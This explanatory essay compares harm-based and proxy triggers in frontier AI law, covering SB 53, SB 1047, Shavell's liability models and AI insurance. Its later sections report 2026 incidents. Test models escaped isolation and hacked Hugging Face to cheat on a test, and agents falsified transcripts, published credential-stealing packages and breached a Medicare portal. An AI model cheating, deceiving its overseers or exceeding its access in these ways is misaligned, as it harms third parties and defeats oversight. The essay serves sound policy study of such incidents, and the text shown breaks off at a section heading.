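# Defining AI catastrophe by harm or by advance proxies

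## What is the difference between a harm trigger and a proxy?

Catastrophic AI risk, in law, is the possibility that an advanced AI model will help cause deaths or damage on a very large scale. California, New York and Illinois had all enacted laws on it by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws concern frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models of their time) and the few companies that build them.

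Every such law needs a trigger, which is a fact or finding that makes a legal duty or power apply. A harm trigger (ex post) is met only by actual damage, such as a number of deaths. A proxy (ex ante) is a stand-in for the harm that a regulator or company can measure before any damage occurs. Examples include the amount of computing used to develop a model, its score on a test of dangerous skills, and the decision to release it to the public. A trigger's threshold is the value at which it applies, such as 50 deaths or 10^26 arithmetic operations.

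A rule meant to prevent mass death has to take effect before mass death occurs. If a company must test its model only after more than 50 people have died, the test comes too late to prevent those deaths. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar earlier approach, in which people assessed risk from harm that had already occurred or speculated about where harm might occur. The paper calls this approach untenable when a model is capable of serious harm or can be stolen, and gives this as the reason governments turned to measures of computing power.

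*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an evidence dilemma in which a premature response can entrench policies that don't work, while a late one leaves society exposed.

### Purpose, coverage and timing

A definition can have three separate functions in a law of this kind. It can state the law's purpose, which is the harm the law is meant to prevent. It can set the law's coverage by determining which companies and models it applies to. It can also set the timing, which is the day or event on which a duty falls due or an official gains a power.

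Harm works very well for defining a law's purpose. Given a figure such as 50 deaths, a company can tell which dangers its safety plan has to address and which it can leave to other laws. But harm is nearly useless for deciding which models the law covers, because nobody knows before a catastrophe whose model will cause it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an overview of the drafting problem, points out that nobody can enforce or obey a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it. Companies left guessing will either do too much out of caution or do too little and be punished.

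A harm trigger comes too late whenever the duty is a preventive one. In November 2026, for example, the Governor of California announced recommendations, not yet law, that would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Whoever drafts the statute will have to define an emergency, and the definition can't rely only on harm that has already happened, such as more than 50 deaths.

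### SB 53, clause by clause

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a good example because it uses both harm and proxies, but for different purposes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* places it between two older approaches, approval before release and liability after the fact. Companies must disclose how they build and test their models and report serious failures.

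The harm sits in the definition of "catastrophic risk". In the full text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, this is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Either must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must be doing at least one of the following:

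- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or from lawful activity of the federal government. Harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count either if the model didn't materially contribute to it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

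The clause sets a numerical threshold for harm, but it covers the risk of that harm, so a catastrophic risk can exist even if nobody dies. The act gives no figure for how likely the 50 casualties must be and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material".

By contrast, the act's coverage depends on the type of model and the amount of computing used to train it, regardless of how dangerous the model is. A "frontier model" is a foundation model (one trained on broad data, for general use, and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing, so the act can apply to it before the model is finished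 or tested.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The act describes these developers as "well-resourced", and revenue serves as a proxy for their ability to handle the paperwork rather than for harm. The threshold was also a result of bargaining. The *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025), a legislative committee's account of the bill, lists the increase from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that legislators made to address opposition.

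The timing rules then attach duties to particular events.

| What sets the duty off | What the developer must do | Who owes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching both the computing and the revenue figure | Publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year | Large frontier developers |
| Releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model | Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
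| Three months passing, or another reasonable schedule | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers |
| Discovering a "critical safety incident" | Report it to the state within 15 days | All frontier developers |
| Discovering that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | All frontier developers |

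In this table, actual catastrophe triggers a duty only in the incident rows, because harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized is one of four kinds of critical safety incident. Under SB 53, the death of 51 people in a qualifying incident therefore triggers a report. Computing power, revenue, a release or a scheduled date triggers the duties that might have prevented the deaths. The 50-casualty figure helps determine what the safety framework must cover, but it doesn't trigger any of those duties.

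The act leaves the middle ground between harm and computing power largely to the companies. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the state sets no such thresholds. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. However, a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

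Legislators seem to have expected the proxies to become outdated. According to its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, with the first report due by January 1, 2027. The list does not include "catastrophic risk". The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can determine before training or deployment that a definition covers it, how easily it can do so, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are sensible tests for deciding which companies the law covers, and a count of deaths would fail the first one because a company can't know it in advance.

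The same 50-death and $1 billion figures have spread to New York's and Illinois's laws and to a Massachusetts bill, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026. The New York law and the Massachusetts bill also adopt the pairing of 10^26 operations with $500 million in revenue. The European Union defines a serious incident much more broadly, including violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment.

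### The chain from harm to computing power

A law could use several other triggers that fall between a mass-casualty event and a count of arithmetic operations. To see how they differ, suppose that a group with no scientific training uses an AI model to produce a pathogen that kills 300 people.

The deaths are the harm. Some months earlier, the group had stolen the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that make up the model. The theft hurt nobody at the time, but it is a precursor event, meaning an observable incident that could have led to catastrophe, whether or not it did.

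Before the theft, there was only a risk that this model would contribute to an attack of this size. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so a risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given severity. Part of the risk came from the model's capabilities. Perhaps it could lead a novice through steps that normally require a specialist. A developer can check for this with a capability evaluation, which tests performance at a dangerous task, and a law can set a capability threshold, a level of performance beyond which a duty applies.

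Another part came from how the model was deployed: who could use it, how many people that included, which tools it could reach, and whether the company used it only internally or let anyone download the weights. The EU's AI Act already treats the number of registered users as one factor in deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. *Beyond Training* (2026) stresses that a model's capability depends partly on how people use it after training, and finds that none of the compute-based regimes it surveys imposes a duty at that stage.

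Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is at the far end. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single calculations on numbers with a decimal point. The threshold in California's SB 53 is 10^26 FLOP, or a hundred million billion billion operations. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOPS, which means floating-point operations per second. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that FLOP measures the calculations that went into a training run, while FLOPS measures the speed of the hardware. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^19 operations per second would need 10^7 seconds, about 116 days, to reach the SB 53 threshold.

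The order harm, precursor event, risk, capability, deployment conditions, training compute roughly reflects how much someone has to assume to get from the measurement to the deaths. Predicting an attack from a theft of weights requires a few assumptions about the thieves. Predicting one from the number of operations used in training requires assumptions about what the model learned, who gets access and what they want. The order is only roughly reverse chronological, since a company decides how to release a model after training it, and usually after testing it.

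### Why the early measures are easier to check

Compute is easy to check mostly because it is an input. A developer knows which chips it is using and for how long, and can estimate the total before the run begins. Capability generally can't be tested until the model is trained, and *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes it as far harder to measure accurately than compute. The same paper describes risk as harder still to measure, since it depends on more than the model. Airlines can quantify risk from a long record of flights and known types of aircraft failure, but AI developers have no such record for systems that change every few months.

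Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Regulators may still prefer to use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes independent audits of leading developers, concedes that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and explain, and more predictable for the companies concerned.

Harm is also fairly easy to check, though. Officials can count deaths and add up insurance claims, even if they then argue about whether the model was responsible. Risk, in the middle of the chain, is probably the hardest to verify. A drafter who moves away from harm to find something easier to check therefore has to move past risk.

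### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

Any proxy will misclassify some cases. It is over-inclusive when it covers cases that don't pose the danger in question and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicts both errors for SB 53, because a fixed compute threshold will miss new models that are just as powerful but took less computing to train, and will keep flagging older, inefficient ones. It reports that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, efficiency doubles three times in four years, so a model that once needed 10^26 operations, the law's threshold, would need about an eighth as many, or 1.25 × 10^25.

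US export controls in the 1990s used a proxy when they defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial machines soon reached the threshold, which made the definition over-inclusive, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly to avoid hurting American computer makers. Later the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

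Moving a threshold usually means either missing fewer dangerous models but burdening more harmless ones, or the reverse. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. Lowering California's computing threshold to 10^25, where the EU's stands, would have raised the count from three to about eighteen. Whether that would have closed a gap or burdened fifteen harmless products depends on what those models could do, which the count of operations doesn't measure. Anthropic's Mythos was not among the three, although its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities had alarmed the White House that spring. That may be only because outsiders had no good estimate of its training compute.

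Companies can also respond to a threshold by staying under it. Brookings mentions the worry that developers will stop just short of 10^26 operations or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold. Some omissions are deliberate. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation, but they left those models out to avoid burdening small firms.

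Unlike a proxy, a harm trigger rarely covers models that aren't dangerous, because it applies only after a catastrophe. But if preventive duties depend on a harm trigger, they don't apply to any dangerous model until the disaster happens, even one whose weights were stolen a week earlier.

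## What does a definition based on harm do well, and when does it come too late?

A rule that takes effect only after a disaster can still change what a company does beforehand, if the company expects to pay for the damage. This legal duty to pay is called liability. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Both have a harm trigger, and both prevent harm only because companies want to avoid paying. Fines and criminal penalties can work the same way if the authorities act only after harm has occurred.

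### The case for waiting until someone is hurt

A trigger based on harm, such as deaths, doesn't apply to harmless models, however much computing went into them, and its meaning stays the same as technology changes. By contrast, California has to review its compute threshold every year. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how courts have adapted liability to new products before. In the mid-twentieth century, injured customers struggled to prove that manufacturers had been negligent, so American law moved to strict liability for defective products. It later moved back toward negligence for faulty designs and missing warnings. According to the paper, a truly strict rule is still viable for AI.

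Enforcement is also cheap, because nobody has to inspect anything until there is an accident. The economist Steven Shavell (2012) illustrates this with restaurants in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Suppose that sprinklers cost $2,000 and cut the chance of a fire from 4% to 1%, and that a fire does $100,000 of harm. A restaurant without sprinklers would owe an average of $4,000 in damages, so it installs them to save money. If each check for sprinklers costs $500, a regulator that checks every restaurant spends $500 per restaurant. A court applying the negligence rule checks only after a fire, which now happens 1% of the time, so it spends an average of $5 per restaurant.

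This saving probably matters less for frontier AI than for restaurants, because only a handful of companies train the largest models. Even an expensive inspection of each one would cost little compared with the harms at issue.

A stronger argument is that AI safety is so new that the state might be wrong about which precautions work. The AI developer Anthropic made this argument in a letter of July 23, 2024 about SB 1047, a California bill that preceded SB 53. Its own leaders had spent months drafting a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. A company that has to pay for catastrophes has a reason to use everything it knows about its models, and it can change its methods without waiting for a new regulation. Anthropic added that honest skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, though "at their own peril".

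But a skeptical company is also risking other people's lives. If it turns out to be wrong and people die, it pays damages only if somebody can sue it and it has the money.

### Shavell's four factors

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) provides the classic framework for choosing between the two approaches. It compares liability with safety regulation on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each approach costs to administer.

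Liability works well when whoever might cause the harm knows more about the risk than the government does. No regulator can know how likely a particular backyard tree is to fall on the neighbor's garage, but regulators may know more when judging the risk takes medical or epidemiological expertise. Frontier AI is a mixed case, because developers understand their own models better than any agency does, but a government is likely to know more about who is trying to build a biological weapon and what is stopping them. Anthropic conceded part of this in a second letter, dated August 21, 2024, which described misuse in biology and cyberattacks as a national security matter that might in theory be best handled at the federal level.

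Liability is weaker against a company that can't pay for the harm it causes, because the company can't lose more than it has. It is also weaker when the company might never be sued. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or the harm may appear only years later, or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Causation is hard to prove under any harm trigger, and would be harder to prove if an attacker used several models or a stolen one. Liability does have the advantage on administrative cost, as the sprinkler example shows.

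Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) puts the main factors into a formula. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, and h the harm if one occurs. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimize

x + p(x) · h

Under liability, the company instead minimizes

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that the company faces a suit if it does harm, y is the value of its assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. A company that would certainly face a suit and could pay in full takes the right amount of care. Otherwise it behaves as though the harm were smaller than it is.

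Regulation doesn't have this weakness, since the company has to meet the standard whatever its assets. But the regulator in the model can't see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest and too lax for the most dangerous.

Shavell tested this with an example in which companies' potential harm ranged evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The best uniform standard, used alone, required each company to spend $86.12 on care. Liability did better or worse than that standard depending on how much the companies owned and how often victims sued.

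| Company's assets | Chance of a suit after harm | Better approach if only one is available | Best required spending if liability applies as well |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

For the two richer groups, the best policy was to use both liability and regulation. Fear of a lawsuit led the more dangerous companies to do more than the minimum, so the regulator could set the minimum lower. For the poorest group, liability was too weak to add anything. Shavell concluded that the law was right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints. His examples of potentially extreme losses include nuclear accidents.

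### A $100 billion accident

The inability-to-pay problem gets worse as the harm grows. Suppose a developer's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $100 billion × 0.001, or $100 million a year. If the developer has $10 billion in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $10 billion × 0.001, or $10 million a year.

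Now suppose that better security would halve the risk and cost $40 million a year. It would save society $50 million a year in expected harm, so the developer ought to buy it. But it would save the developer only $5 million a year, so a developer that cares only about money wouldn't buy it. If victims also had only a 50% chance of winning a lawsuit, the developer's saving would fall to $2.5 million.

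A regulator could require the security measures. The developer can easily afford $40 million, but could never pay $100 billion. Shavell makes the same point about a restaurant with only $10,000 in assets. Its expected liability without sprinklers is 4% of $10,000, or $400, which is far less than the sprinklers cost. A fine of a few thousand dollars that it was certain to face would persuade it to install them.

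A developer with $10 billion in assets doesn't represent the whole industry. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examined whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, which he thought was about the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and would have survived. Many of the startups would probably have gone bankrupt, leaving victims with only part of what they were owed. Trout thought that Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might be able to raise the money if its investors weren't scared off.

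Those valuations are out of date. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the Associated Press reported a first-day closing price that valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion. For a company that could pay $100 billion, min(h, y) equals the full harm and the gap in the example disappears. So the objection is now much weaker for the largest developers. It is also weak for harms near the bottom of SB 53's range, since these companies or their insurers could easily pay for $1 billion in property damage.

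Market value overstates what victims could collect, though. Much of it reflects profits that investors expect, and a catastrophe caused by the company's own model could suddenly wipe out many of those profits. The example still fits smaller developers well. Some harms also exceed anyone's assets. If courts awarded $10 million for each death, a pandemic that killed a million people would create a liability of $10 trillion, more than five times Anthropic's value on its first day of trading.

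Trout came to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem. He asks whether the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident, and his gut answer is no. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. If he is right, the case for harm triggers in general is weaker, because even a company that can pay in full may not respond much to the prospect of paying.

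### The 2024 dispute over SB 1047

California legislators had to choose between these approaches in 2024. The July version of SB 1047 would have required developers of very expensive models to write a safety and security protocol, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued for large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued guidance on what the protocols should contain.

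Anthropic objected to what it called "pre-harm enforcement" and, in the July letter, asked legislators to rely on deterrence instead. Developers would have to publish a protocol, but the state wouldn't prescribe its contents. If a catastrophe (mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage) then occurred, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor protocol had materially contributed to the catastrophe would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

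This would have been a heavier responsibility than most manufacturers bear. Anthropic pointed out that courts wouldn't blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used one of its laptops to plan an attack, since the maker has no realistic way to prevent that. Developers can in principle train an AI model to refuse to help, so in Anthropic's view they have a duty to investigate how people might misuse it.

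The proposal would also have let the state act before any harm occurred if a developer failed to produce or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

Legislators amended the bill in August. The amendments limited developers' civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. They also eliminated the Frontier Model Division, moved its main tasks to an existing agency, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases.

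By the final text of *SB 1047*, enforcement depended much more on harm. The penalty for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing. Harm much smaller than a catastrophe was enough to trigger this penalty, including bodily harm to one person or damage to property, if a violation of the act had caused it. In one respect the legislators went further than Anthropic had asked. A developer that published no protocol but put nobody in danger would not have faced this penalty, although the Attorney General could still have sought an injunction ordering it to comply.

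The duties still applied before any harm occurred. Developers had to assess whether a model could cause critical harm, undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Other clauses dealt with the weaknesses Shavell had identified in liability. Developers had to take reasonable care that harms could be traced to their models, which would have made it harder for them to escape lawsuits. Courts could look past a corporate structure a developer had set up to avoid paying, and contracts that shifted liability onto customers were void.

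In its August letter, Anthropic described the amended bill as halfway between its proposal and the original bill. It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the drawbacks, but said it wasn't certain. Its remaining worries included the state's power to set binding rules for auditors and the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". Legislators had also kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, though Anthropic had asked for 15 days.

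After Governor Newsom's veto, some of these ideas returned in SB 53, including the 15-day deadline. Anthropic endorsed that bill in 2025 because it relied on disclosure instead of what the company called "prescriptive technical mandates". Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*, reports that by October 2026 the company had gone further, telling Newsom that officials should be able to seek court orders blocking the release of risky models. The July 2024 letter had already accepted state action against imminent catastrophic risks, so this isn't a complete reversal. But a court order that blocks a release is pre-harm enforcement, which Anthropic, one of the most prominent advocates of deterrence, now supports.

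### Liability and insurance proposals since SB 1047

Liability gained support in Washington in 2026. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Trump administration had embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflicts over who will pay. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers.

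A month after reporting the administration's liability push, Eastland (2026), in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, described a partly conflicting recommendation from the president's AI task force to ease liability in exchange for openness. Companies that fear lawsuits have a reason to keep quiet about what goes wrong, so under a strict harm trigger they may withhold the information a government needs to prevent the next accident.

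One response to companies that can't pay is to punish them in other ways. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes a case for strict-liability crimes when a developer's AI agents create systemic risks to society. Its model is the chemical industry, where British law can hold a company responsible for a dangerous leak even if it wasn't negligent. But the paper also says that users can still get around models' safeguards after more than twenty years of research, so the threat of conviction may add little if developers are already trying as hard as they can. People also disagree about who should be liable. French President Emmanuel Macron wants liability to fall first on AI companies, not their chief executives, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Liability Should Fall First on AI Companies, Not CEOs* (2026).

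Compulsory insurance is a more promising remedy because, although the insurer pays out only after harm occurs, the developer pays for its risks every year, before anyone is hurt. If a private insurer covers $20 billion of damage and puts the chance of a full payout at 1 in 1,000 a year, it has to charge at least $20 million a year. If the developer improves its security and the insurer halves its estimate, the minimum falls to $10 million. The insurer can also inspect the developer, or refuse to cover it unless it meets certain standards.

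But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become careless. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, acknowledges that insurers in other industries have underpriced risks to win business and have even encouraged clients to hide information. He expects a broad insurance mandate to do little good and instead proposes a narrow one that would cover only catastrophic risks from a few major developers. Ideally, these developers would buy coverage from a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and none could meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

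The market isn't moving in that direction by itself. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI and proposes government measures to build a market. The insurers' caution is understandable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) draws on long-established criteria for what insurers can cover, including that they can assess the probability and severity of a loss and that the largest possible loss is limited. A catastrophe caused by AI arguably meets neither criterion.

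*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) puts the limit of private insurance in the low tens of billions of dollars, close to Trout's $20 billion. It places the collapse of critical infrastructure, systemic economic disruption, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear disasters beyond that limit and considers them all but uninsurable. These are many of the dangers that frontier AI laws exist to prevent. Trout suggests elsewhere that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters too large for private insurers and spend the money on safety. For a disaster that left nobody to compensate, the premiums would amount to a tax on risk, and officials would have to estimate that risk beforehand, as a regulator does.

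### Harm that no court can repair

Compensation can pay to rebuild a power station, but it can't bring back the dead or recall a pathogen that has spread around the world. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom commissioned around the time of the veto, warns that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause severe and potentially irreversible harms, though it notes that experts disagree about how likely these are. Liability for such harms is valuable only as a deterrent, because a judgment after the fact comes too late to do the victims much good.

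Deterrence also depends on companies knowing the odds of a catastrophe, and if one has never happened, there is no record to estimate them from. Courts judge reasonable care partly by earlier accidents, and insurers set prices in much the same way. Suppose the true yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster is 1 in 1,000, but a developer believes it is 1 in 100,000. The developer will act as though the expected harm were $1 million a year instead of $100 million, even if it could pay for all the damage. In Shavell's model, regulation can correct this mistake when the regulator knows something about the risk that companies don't.

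Regulators can gather evidence about AI catastrophes without waiting for the first one. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments draw on modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, as well as observed harms. A liability case can use the same evidence, but only after someone has been harmed and sues.

In the extreme case, a disaster destroys the courts or kills everyone who might have sued. The chance of facing a suit, q in Shavell's formula, is then zero, so the company's expected liability is also zero, however rich it is. Its managers would still want to stay alive, but the law would give them no further reason to be careful.

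## Can an incident that hurt nobody serve as the trigger?

A developer may discover that someone has stolen a model's weights months before the thieves hurt anyone. A law can be triggered during that time if it requires an incident but doesn't require that anyone was hurt. This is the smallest possible change to a harm-based trigger, because an official still only has to establish that something happened and doesn't have to estimate what might happen next.

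### The same four incidents, with and without an injury

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, has the same four but drops SB 53's injury requirement from two of them. The table compares the bill with SB 53's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

| Event | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
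| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out | Counts only if death or bodily injury results | Counts |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Counts | Counts |
| The developer loses control of a model | Counts only if it causes death or bodily injury | Counts |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and only if it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Same as SB 53 |

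In the earlier example, a group steals a model's weights and some months later kills 300 people with a pathogen. Under SB 53, the theft becomes a critical safety incident only when the first victim falls ill. The developer then has 15 days to report it, and the report may help the police find the culprits but can't prevent the release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened. The government would then have months to look for the thieves and warn companies that sell synthetic DNA.

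The bill might replace California's rule rather than add to it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would bar states from imposing their own new incident-reporting obligations, and the clause is aimed at SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. The bill's emergency power to suspend a model depends on a finding of risk, so no incident in the table would be enough by itself to trigger it.

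### The Hugging Face breach

SB 53's injury condition mattered within the law's first year. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models in an environment without internet access. The models got out and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that they did this to cheat on the test. They also broke into some of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had never meant to release, and called the incident a "warning shot".

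California didn't require OpenAI to report any of this. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but they hadn't injured anyone. The attack also fell short of the act's casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophe.

Deception was the closest fit under SB 53. According to the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, some of the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) falsified their own transcripts. SB 53 excludes deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking. The exclusion is therefore narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A lawyer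 could argue that the falsified transcripts qualified if they showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could have argued the opposite just as easily, since SB 53 doesn't explain how to measure the increase.

An incident trigger that didn't require injury might have taken effect before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and getting forbidden internet access. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 didn't know how significant this was, and testing resumed. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted missing a chance to stop the attack.

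Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after OpenAI's incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A trigger that requires injury therefore excludes a type of event that at least three major developers have now experienced.

### The European definition, limb by limb

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. An incident is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes. LawAI explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, they added rules for the underlying models but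 never adapted the definition to them. Applied literally to the Hugging Face breach, it gives these results:

- **Death or serious harm to a person's health:** one victim is enough, but the breach had none.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure:** Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law.
- **Infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights:** a large leak of personal data might qualify, but nothing on the public record points to an infringement serious enough.
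- **Serious harm to property or the environment:** this is the only plausible fit, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects, and the agents didn't physically damage anything.

SB 53 is broader on the last point because it counts intangible property, but most hacks don't reach its $1 billion threshold. Legislators in both places defined an incident by its physical or financial results, while the worrying part of this incident was what the models had shown they could and would do.

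The Commission has tried to fix the problem with guidelines that interpret "serious incidents" to include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. They give cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters as examples. Exfiltration means copying the parameters out of a secure environment, and in self-exfiltration the model does the copying. LawAI argues from the word "self" that a model can be the attacker in a reportable breach as well as the target. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the act, supports this reading. It requires signatories, including OpenAI, to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, even indirectly.

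Neither document binds a court or explains what makes a breach "serious". LawAI suggests looking at facts such as the models' escape from isolation and the number of agents involved (roughly 700 took part in the attack). Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers a model that its developer never put on the European market. But the Commission is the sole enforcer, so companies have good reason to take its reading seriously.

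OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach but didn't report a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the company filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

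In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Australia's prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". A trigger that required deaths or serious damage would not have applied. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government didn't hear of the breach until September, and LawAI notes that OpenAI hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about it.

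OpenAI may have had defensible legal reasons for treating the incidents differently, since the Commission's reading of the definition is open to dispute. This ambiguity is a weakness, because a company that reads the definition broadly will report more of its own failures than a competitor that reads it narrowly, and the regulator can't easily tell whether the competitor is safer or just reports less.

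Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that in October the AI Office began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, while lawyers disputed whether the act applied. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews's reporting, adds that the companies had already volunteered documents, which the office found insufficient.

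### Observable events or the developer's judgment

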